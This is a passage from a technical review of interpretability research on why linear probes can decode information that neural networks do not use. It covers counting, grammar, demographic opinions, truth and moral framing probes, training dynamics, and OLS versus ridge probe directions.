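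| Token | Middle layers: probe | Middle layers: patching | Final layers: probe | Final layers: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Weak | Changes the answer | Over 90% accurate | No effect |
| CLS | Over 90% accurate | No effect | Accurate | Changes the answer |

Part of the result for shape tokens follows from the design. The classifier reads only CLS after the last layer, so nothing could use what the shape tokens hold at that point. Attention in the layers just before could still have read the shape tokens, but apparently didn't.

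The CLS token in the middle layers is a different case. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to it from the shape tokens. If so, a patch there replaces only what the token has accumulated so far, and later layers keep adding information from the original image, which outweighs the patch. The count in CLS at that stage may therefore contribute to the answer even if patching it alone can't change the answer.

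### Used but hard to decode

Since patching the middle-layer shape tokens changes the answer, they must hold something about the count, even though the probe extracted little of it.

Each token may hold only part of the information. Suppose the network averages two tokens that hold n + e and n − e, where n is the count and e is a random number that varies between images. Either token alone gives a poor estimate of n, but the average is exact. If n is 4 and e is 3, the tokens hold 7 and 1. If we patch in the first token's value for a count of 6 and the same e, the 7 becomes 9. The output is then (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the patch moves the answer halfway from 4 to 6.

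Huang and Chang found similar partial changes. Patching a rectangle's token from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone raised the model's answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. With a four-shape image, patching two tokens raised the answer to 3 in some layers, but patching three never raised it to 4.

The probe scores may also be weak because the probes had too little training data for the number of dimensions. The dataset had only 1,000 images, a quarter of them reserved for testing, and each token has 768 dimensions. But the same amount of data was enough in the final layers, so the count was at least harder to extract in the middle layers.

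A probe can also fail because it is trained to decode the wrong variable. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study of the Othello-playing network, found that linear probes decoded the board poorly. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes get only about 75% of squares right when they classify pieces as black or white, but up to 99.5% when they classify them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, which is the kind of property that a linear probe can't read. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network uses the information about whose piece it is, since editing that information with simple vector arithmetic controlled the network's behaviour.

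In other cases, linear methods fail because of how the network stores information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a separate set of directions for each position, but swapping values along those directions never worked. These networks stored the symbols at different scales, much as the number 372 stores 3, 7 and 2 as hundreds, tens and ones. Interventions that allowed for the scaling worked 83% to 87% of the time.

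A network can also use information that explains little of a layer's variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs a simple and a complicated property of its input, and gets both right on new data. In the layer before the output, the simple property explains over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. A linear probe could still find both, because the output layer is linear, but a researcher who looked only at the directions with the most variance would miss the complicated one.

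Missing a variable that the network uses is at least as serious as finding one that it doesn't use. A successful probe gives researchers a place to intervene, so a follow-up experiment can correct the mistake. After a failed probe, they are likely to look elsewhere and have no reason to return. People who cite a failed probe as evidence that a model doesn't track something make the same inference that fails here.

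### What either method would have suggested alone

Interventions have blind spots too, because a patch that has no effect says nothing about what the activation holds. Someone who had run only one kind of experiment could reasonably have drawn these conclusions:

| Case | From probes alone | From interventions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | The model tracks depth and uses it to match brackets | The model looks up the opening bracket and has no record of depth |
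| Digits | The D token computes the quotient and passes it on | The D token holds only the requested position |
| Shape tokens, middle layers | They describe individual shapes, with little about the total | Each one holds the total count |
| Shape tokens, final layers | They supply the count to the classifier | They hold nothing about the count |
| CLS token, middle layers | The model has settled on its answer | Counting hasn't reached this token yet |

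Every entry is either wrong or claims more than the evidence supports. The entries based on interventions are mostly right about what determines the answer but wrong about what the activations contain.

### Whether small models are a fair guide

These studies show that ordinary training can produce a mismatch between what probes can decode and what later layers use. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in large models, or about what those models do instead.

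Sharma and colleagues point out that their tasks depend on finding a single token, which may favour one sharp attention link. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found a messier mechanism in seven larger language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, as they closed one to four parentheses in a line of code. Many heads and neurons each promoted an answer, and most were reliable only on a narrow range of inputs. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, but the whole model averaged 96% because it gave that head too little weight, and worse components sometimes outweighed it.

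Size can also change the format. The symbol-repeating networks with 512 or 1,024 dimensions had a separate linear subspace for each position, and swapping these subspaces worked at least 91% of the time. Conclusions drawn only from the small networks would have been wrong for these larger ones. Networks of the same size can differ too. In one extra run, the bracket model did its lookup in the first layer instead of the second.

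Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, similarly found that heads that attend to the previous token developed in much the same way across training runs of language models of four sizes, but their positions in the network were less consistent. This suggests that the kind of mechanism generalizes across models better than its location does.

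Negative ablation results probably become less informative as models grow, because wider layers have more room for copies of a variable. In pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters, Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 directions and made the variable undecodable in only 4 of 16 cases.

Counting gives the closest comparison with larger models. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched image tokens in large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and found that these tokens strongly influenced the count only before about layer 15. The correct number began to appear among the model's top candidate words between layers 19 and 26. As in the small vision transformer, the image tokens influenced the answer before it was easy to read.

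*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a larger gap. Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct number of blocks of every colour for 3.0% of objects, while a probe on the visual features entering its language model did so for 65.0%. However, only the probe had been trained on the task, using 800 examples. After fine-tuning on 800 examples with its vision component frozen, the model scored 68.6%. Much of the original gap may therefore be due to the probe's additional training.

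*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information that a probe can decode can affect a model's answer. In four vision-language models, probes often decoded the right count when the model gave a wrong one. Shifting activations along the probe's direction, from the model's answer towards the true count, improved accuracy, while shifting them in random directions reduced it. The later layers can evidently respond to the probe's direction. But the experimenters used the correct answer to choose each shift, so the gain doesn't show how much the models rely on that direction without intervention.

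## Language models that hold information without using it

Researchers have no known solution to check pretrained language models against, so they have compared what probes decode with what the models get right, edited the models' activations, and studied the same model at different stages of training.

### Grammar

If models use the grammar that probes find, models whose grammar is easier to decode might also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. A probe's score is the share of links it gets right. They measured the models' grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains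 a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Probe scores explained almost none of the differences between models' BLiMP scores. The adjusted R² was 0.05 for one probe, 0.04 for another and slightly below zero for the third. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to had a significant relationship with any of the probes. That relationship may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests.

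Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single sentences. In a test of subject–verb agreement, the crucial link should be the one between the subject and its verb. The probe's success at finding the crucial link matched the model's success on the test pair only 40% to 60% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

This makes a probe's score a poor guide to how well a model will do. The result is weaker evidence that the models don't use the grammar they hold, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on any activations. A model could use the tree and still fail a pair for another reason, such as not having learned an irregular verb. The probes also learned one set of conventions for drawing trees, which the models may not share. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. The best overall fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28,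 so there may be a modest relationship that the study was too small to confirm.

### The opinions of demographic groups

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They tell the model that it is, for example, a young Democrat, and ask it a poll question. The answers differ much less between groups than real people's answers do. The model might lack information about how the groups differ, or it might hold this information without using it. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) and *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separate the representation of demographic groups from its causal effect.

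Robbani compared the language model Mistral-7B with Pew Research Center polls covering 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age and party. For every pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their poll answers were and how far apart the model's activations for them were. If both measures rank the pairs in a similar order, the activations generally place groups with similar opinions closer together than groups with different ones. This is different from decodability, because a probe could decode each group's opinions even if the activations placed similar groups far apart.

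The map was usually clearer in a single attention head's output than in the whole residual stream. For groups defined by religion and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.60 with the real distances, while the best point in the stream had 0.26. Part of that gap is due to chance, since the best head was picked from 1,024 and the best point from only 33. When Robbani chose the best head and the best point on one part of the data and scored them on another, heads still did better for five of the six pairs of attributes.

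The likely reason is that the stream sums the outputs of every head and MLP, so other content can obscure the contribution of a few heads. Random 128-dimensional projections of the stream did no better than the full stream, so the smaller size of a head's output doesn't explain the difference. A trained linear probe might lose less by reading from the stream, because it can ignore directions it doesn't need, while Robbani's distances include all of them.

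To measure use, Robbani first replaced the whole identity in the prompt. On average this moved the model's predictions towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, on a scale where its total error was about 0.37. Robbani then patched all 32 heads of a layer at the token that names the identity. Layer 11 was chosen in advance because it contained the head with the most consistent map:

| Attributes | Faithfulness of the map | p-value for patching layer 11 |
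|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Only the result for race and ideology remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the map for that pair was among the least faithful. Six pairs of attributes are too few to establish that faithfulness and use are unrelated, but they provide no evidence that more faithful maps are used more.

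In another of Robbani's results, a probe on one head predicted the groups' real answers 21% to 31% more closely than the model's own answers did. This is weak evidence that the model holds unused information about the groups, because the probe was easily beaten by a baseline that ignored the group and predicted the average answer other groups gave to the same question. On individual questions, the probe was almost useless for ranking the groups. Its correlation with the true order was between −0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. The probe had probably learned what people in general say to each question, because its training data included other groups' answers to it. The faithful map appears when distances are averaged over hundreds of questions. For any single question, the model may hold little information about group differences that its answers could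 fail to use.

Models do use demographic information for some outputs. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that models form linear representations of a user's demographics from hints such as names and occupations, and that these representations affect the careers the models recommend.

### Splitting a truth probe into parts

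A probe's direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to be deceptive and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, an existing probe direction separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. Removing that whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model does use something along it.

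They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active by an amount fᵢ, the output of a probe with weights w is approximately:

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by gradient, meaning how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features, and 12 of the top 100, appeared in both rankings. Finally, they removed different sets of 16 features:

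| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The best-aligned features had a fairly weak effect on the answers. But alignment alone doesn't determine how much a feature contributes even to the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, 16 features changed nearly as many answers as removing the entire direction. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is mainly a warning against interpreting a probe by its weights alone. (They avoided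 an ordinary logistic probe because the features it weighted most depended heavily on how its training penalised large weights.)

Activation does not explain all of the mismatch. The features high in both rankings barely changed the probe's output, yet they changed twice as many answers as the best-aligned features. A researcher who judged edits by their effect on the probe would have chosen the set that changed fewer answers.

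It is also unclear whether the model is using truth here. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Those features could be pushing the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a clear case, in three models that were checking arithmetic, of a subspace that seemed to represent whether the sum was correct but instead tracked the model's own answer. Distributed alignment search had found that the subspace could steer wrong answers to right ones, but on new examples a probe on it decoded the model's answer perfectly and the correct answer only at chance.

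### How training can connect information to a reader

Training can make a network start using information it already holds, without changing that information. Suppose retraining changes only the output weights of the toy adding network, from 0, 1 and 0 to 1, 0 and 0. For the input (2, 5, 4), the output changes from 11 to 7, because the i + j unit now determines it. The hidden units hold the same values as before, so any probe on them gets the same score.

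Fine-tuning usually adjusts every layer, but it can work in much the same way. If the residual stream already contains the information a new task needs, training can lower the loss by adjusting the weights of a few components that read it. This is a smaller change than learning to compute the information from scratch.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue in *Decoded but Unused* (2026) that this happens with moral judgement. They compared two versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B, one that had only been pretrained on text and one that had also been tuned to follow instructions. They wrote 100 moral dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each in a version sympathetic to the person acting and a version condemning them. They asked whether the actions were justified and measured how much the sympathetic version raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No":

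| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Alignment of framing with judgement at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the framings in both versions, but only the tuned version's verdict changed. The scores are logits, so a shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000.

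The alignment in the last row is the cosine between two directions. One is the average difference between activations for sympathetic and condemning versions. The other is the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Yes" and "No", so moving an activation along it directly favours one answer. A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are the same. Using unrounded values, the tuned model's alignment is 8.4 times as large as the pretrained model's, partly because the pretrained value is so close to zero. Even in the tuned model, the two directions are about 72 degrees apart.

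Interventions on the tuned model suggest how information about framing reaches the verdict. Ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 wrote most strongly towards "Yes" when the framing was sympathetic. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect. At layer 20, before those heads, removing four framing directions perpendicular to the judgement direction reduced the shift by 82%. So the residual stream already contained information about framing at layer 20, in a form that the unembedding step couldn't read directly, and later components turned it into a verdict.

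This also means that low alignment can't establish that information is unused. At layer 20 of the tuned model, alignment was below 0.05, about the same as in the pretrained model, yet the framing information there had a large effect on the answer. The better evidence that the pretrained model didn't use this information is that reframing a dilemma didn't change its answer.

But the pretrained model may not have been judging the dilemmas at all. The confidence interval around its average shift runs from −0.09 to 0.16, which implies that shifts on individual dilemmas were typically around 0.6, compared with over 13 for the tuned model. Training a model only to continue text does little to make it use "Yes" and "No" as verdicts, so tuning may have taught it the whole task of giving a verdict, rather than just connecting framing to a judgement it was already making.

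It is also unclear whether the tuned model uses the same representation as the pretrained one. Konrad and colleagues didn't compare framing directions between the two versions, reasoning that different checkpoints can have differently rotated coordinates. But instruction tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so they could have trained a probe on one version and tested it on the other. They found a positive shift in all ten instruction-tuned models they tried, but compared only Gemma-3-4B with its pretrained version.

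Other studies also found moral information in models before tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) separated moral content from ordinary social norms in all seven pretrained models it tested, for each of five moral foundations. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also recovered a subspace for moral endorsement from pretrained models, but found that supervised fine-tuning reshapes it.

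Researchers agree less on whether pretrained models lack the connection to the output. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured the effects of attention heads on pairs of moral sentences in seven models, before and after instruction tuning. The heads already had effects before tuning. Tuning changed the total size of these effects by between −48% and +20%, but hardly changed how they were divided among the heads. For that kind of moral content, tuning seems to have adjusted the strength of existing connections.

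### Where in the model the information matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models that process both images and text. They removed the direction separating the average text representation from the average image representation while the models solved text-only problems.

In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at layer 5 cut accuracy on following navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points, probably because there was little left to remove. Once the layer's average is subtracted, the activations at layer 20 vary less along this direction than along a random one. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that layer 20 still holds the information without the model using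 it. A probe restricted to this direction was also most accurate at the layer where removing it did the most damage, so decodability and use peaked at the same layer.

Training seems to have created the dependence in Chameleon. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, cut navigation accuracy by just 2 points. In the Qwen family, however, a direction taken from an image-and-text model already had a sizeable effect in a text-only model.

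A better example of decodability without use comes from BAGEL, a model with one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. A probe along the understanding pathway's direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction lowered accuracy on spatial problems no more than on logic problems. Removing the generation pathway's direction lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. That effect wasn't purely spatial, since the removal also lowered accuracy on a set of maths word problems by 53.6 points.

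The model does use information on the understanding pathway. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from it at once, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 points on logic problems. But spatial information is so mixed with other information there that removing it separately didn't work.

### Readable early in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Xun tested eight of the many saved copies that Pythia's developers released from each model's training, using four kinds of task. The paper is the primary source for the report that these models become readable before they become steerable. The lag is measured in training steps, not layers.

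At training step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could already decode the correct answer in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this did no more than adding a random direction. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. With 48 tests, about two would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so one helpful case is weak evidence of steering. "Readable before steerable" therefore overstates the result, because it implies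 that the models later became steerable, and they never reliably did by this method.

The experiment doesn't show that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, the largest model's answers depended on the same property that the probe decoded, so the information must have reached the output. The model probably used a different direction or place from the one Xun edited.

The early harm may have come from the edit pushing activations far outside their normal range. Xun's standard edit had a length of 1 at every checkpoint, but in the largest model, the typical size of an activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. The edit was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect where the standard edit had none. But the standard edit's largest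 effect anywhere was 0.016, which is below the noise level for the two biggest models, so the test could have missed small effects in them.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also used Pythia, and measured whether probes could decode which items a prompt had paired. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, decodability rose from each checkpoint to the next, but the directions that most affected the output showed no detectable trend towards aligning with that information. This supports Xun's claim that what probes can decode and what affects the output develop separately. In two of the smaller models, the pairings never became reliably decodable, which shows that information isn't always readable from the start.

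### Other reasons for finding no effect

An edit can fail because it is too weak or in the wrong layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters between English and Chinese. Every model switched completely both ways, but only at some combinations of layer and strength, and the best layers differed between models. An experimenter who had tried only one layer and one strength could easily have concluded that the steering direction had no effect.

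A test may find no effect because the direction was badly estimated, even if the model uses the information. Zhang and colleagues first found no effect in Chameleon-30B, the larger version of the model, across 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They had estimated the direction without giving the model any real images. They then estimated it again from images processed by the model's own tokenizer, and the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one. Removing the new direction from the middle layers did 33.2 points more damage to navigation than to logic.

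Redundancy may explain other null results. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that probes decoded the task from Llama-3.2-3B with 100% accuracy at positions where replacing the activation in any of the 28 layers never transferred the task. The paper concludes that the model spreads the task over many positions. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the direction from the early layers of Emu3, an image-and-text model, damaged almost exactly the same tasks as removing it from the late layers, so the model may hold two copies of the information. Robbani patched one layer at a time and acknowledges that copies in other layers could explain some of the missing effects.

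Changing the input avoids all three problems. When Robbani swaps the identity in a prompt, or Konrad and colleagues reframe a dilemma, every copy of the information changes at once and by a realistic amount, whatever directions the model stores it in. If the output still doesn't change, the information has no net effect on it. Null results of this kind are the most convincing ones among the studies of large models.

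These results apply only to the output the researchers measured. Pretrained Gemma's choice between "Yes" and "No" didn't depend on whether a story was sympathetic or condemning. Its prediction of the story's next sentence would very likely depend on this, since a condemning narrator tends to keep condemning.

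## Why an accurate probe can point in a direction the network ignores

Many of the null results so far came from editing a direction that a probe had found. When such an edit has no effect, the network may not use the information, or the probe may have found a poor direction for information the network does use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a statistical reason to expect poor directions from ordinary least squares (OLS), the simplest probe for a numerical target. OLS fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries to a number, such as a birth year, by minimising the squared error. The paper compares OLS with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

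### One weight per direction

The calculation is easiest along a layer's principal directions, which are perpendicular axes chosen so that the activations' positions along different axes are uncorrelated. Let zⱼ be the position of example j along one axis and fⱼ its target value, both with the average subtracted. Because the axes are uncorrelated, we can solve for each weight separately. The weight w on this axis minimises

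Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for OLS. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives:

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

Even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it in a finite sample, typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ is the standard deviation of activations along the direction and σ_f is that of the target. OLS divides this covariance by the direction's variance, σᵥ², so the typical weight is σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ approaches zero. In ridge regression, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

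Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 10,000, so that λ/n is 1.25. One direction is quiet and unrelated to the target, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network uses the other:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | OLS weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.0001 | about 0.00011 | about 1.1 | about 0.00009 |
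| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The large OLS weight on the quiet direction barely changes the probe's predictions, because it multiplies a number that is usually around 0.01, but it does change the probe's direction. With only these two directions, the OLS probe points 77 degrees away from the used direction, while the ridge probe is within 0.05 degrees of it.

The effect of an intervention depends on the probe's direction. Suppose two activations differ by 4 along the used direction and hardly at all along the quiet one. Swapping their components along the OLS probe's direction moves each activation only about 0.19 along the used direction, or 5% of the difference. With a hundred quiet directions like this one, the figure falls to about 0.05%. So a probe can decode the target well even when intervening along its direction has almost no effect on the output.

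Statisticians have long known that ordinary least squares estimates are unstable along directions in which the data vary little, but they worried about predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues applied the point to interventions and tested it on two networks.

### A transformer that tracks hidden states

The first test used a four-layer transformer from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), trained on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. This process has three states and three symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer needs a "belief", a probability for each state given the symbols so far.

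The correct output for any belief is therefore known exactly. An observer who is certain that the process is in the first state should give that state's favoured symbol a probability of about 77%. If an edit changes the belief so that the observer is certain of the second state instead, that probability should fall to about 11%.

The earlier paper showed that linear probes can decode the belief from the residual stream. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the final activations for every possible string of one to eight symbols. They made the smallest edit to the activations that changed a probe's reading to a new belief, and compared the network's resulting prediction with the correct one for that belief. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the two predictions.

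### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second test used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the layer-8 activation at the end of the name, then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's. Here the intervention loss is the squared difference between the decade the model then predicts (averaged over its digit probabilities) and the decade of the person the new value came from.

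They chose birth years because Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions that change the years Llama 2 gives. The 13-billion-parameter model normally gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. Pushing its activations further along one direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957, 1964 and later years. Since such directions exist, if a probe for this kind of information fails to steer the model, the problem is probably with the probe.

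For both networks, Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS, which learns directions from the results of interventions:

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
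| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(Beliefs take up two dimensions, so for the small transformer the angles are between planes.)

In both networks, the OLS probe was the most accurate decoder but the least effective for steering. Its intervention loss on Llama was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The DAS direction had the largest effect on Llama's answers but explains only about 31% of the variance in birth years, compared with 93% for the OLS probe on the data it was fitted to.

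Even the best directions gave only partial control of Llama. A loss of 6.4 means a typical error of two and a half decades. A model that gave everyone the average decade might score about 7, if its normal answers vary about as much as the true decades do, so the losses alone don't prove that the edited answers followed the other person's birth year. The steady progression of years that Heinzerling and Inui found is better evidence that birth-year directions exist.

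### What new data reveals

Testing the probe on new people exposes the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the people, the OLS probe's loss rose from 0.05 on those people to 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Fitting noise would produce almost exactly this jump in loss. With p dimensions and n examples, the textbook estimate is that OLS loss rises by a factor of (n/(n − p))² from training data to new data. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the probe had 6,400 examples, so the factor is about 7.7, which would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.39. The same estimate implies that with unlimited data the OLS probe's loss would be about 0.14, lower than the ridge probe's. So with enough examples, the OLS probe might predict better on new data too, but it is unclear whether it would then steer any better.

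This is roughly what happens in the small transformer. On strings left out of the fitting, the OLS probe had a loss of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but steering with the OLS probe had almost no effect. A researcher who chose the probe that was more accurate on new data would have picked the one that barely steers the model.

Sampling noise can't explain the main result for the small transformer, because the researchers fitted the probes to every possible string, weighted by its probability. Emneby and colleagues leave open why low-variance directions in this model have any covariance with the belief. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, or a standard deviation of about a billionth, held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. The probe may therefore have been fitting rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

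### Whether the quiet directions are really unused

In Llama, 120 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero. If none of the directions were related to birth year, we would expect about 11 by chance. So a small minority of directions do carry information about birth year, while most of the rest could be noise.

Swapping the directions with the most OLS weight one at a time hardly changed the output. Several inert directions could still combine into one that affects the output, so Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 directions with the most OLS weight and found no combination that worked. In Llama, those 100 directions hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the result doesn't rule out an effective combination among the others. In the small transformer, the same check covered over 99.9% of the squared weight.

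All of these tests make smaller edits along directions in which activations vary less. A typical swap along the OLS direction is about 13 times smaller than one along the ridge direction in Llama, and thousands of times smaller in the small transformer. The OLS directions are therefore causally inert in the sense that edits within the activations' normal range have almost no effect, but a later layer might still respond to a larger edit.

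A researcher whose edit has failed should check the probe before drawing conclusions about the layer. The choice of probe could explain some of the earlier null results. For example, removing the distance directions may have done so little harm to the bracket-matching transformers because the probe had picked quiet directions, which account for very little of the activation.

### How far to trust the ridge probe

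Emneby and colleagues used causal data to choose the ridge probe, trying about a dozen penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. The chosen probe unsurprisingly steers better than OLS. Its direction also came within 26 to 29 degrees of the DAS direction, which is more interesting because the data used to fit each candidate included no intervention results. That is close for a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can also find directions the network doesn't normally use, but the rough agreement between two such different methods is reassuring.

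The theory explains why OLS goes wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression will find the direction the network uses. Suppose the network uses a quiet direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and ignores the direction with variance 4 and covariance 1. OLS would give the quiet direction a weight of 80 and the other a weight of 0.25, so it would point almost exactly along the direction the network uses. With λ at 10,000, ridge regression would give them weights of 0.006 and 0.19, so it would point almost exactly along the direction the network ignores.

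A penalty can also be too large. In Llama, the intervention loss fell as λ increased and then rose again, likely because a huge penalty makes the variance in the divisor negligible, so each weight becomes proportional to the direction's covariance with birth year. Llama's highest-variance principal direction has a variance of 25,570. Even if it were unrelated to birth year, sampling noise would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8, more than that of the direction the network uses in the worked example. The best ridge probe gave this direction little weight, so it wasn't simply favoring directions with high variance.

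It is also unclear whether these directions represent birth year specifically. When Heinzerling and Inui edited Llama-2-7B along a direction for one property, the model's answers about other properties shifted almost as consistently as its answers about the intended one. The average rank correlation between edit size and answer was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. The model may use a more general direction for larger or later values.

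### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists already knew that a decoder can put large weights on measurements that contain none of the signal being decoded. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first measures a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second measures only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that both channels contain the brain signal.

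This decoder's second weight is useful and would remain even with unlimited data. A probe can therefore work on new data and still point in a misleading direction, even when sampling noise isn't the cause.

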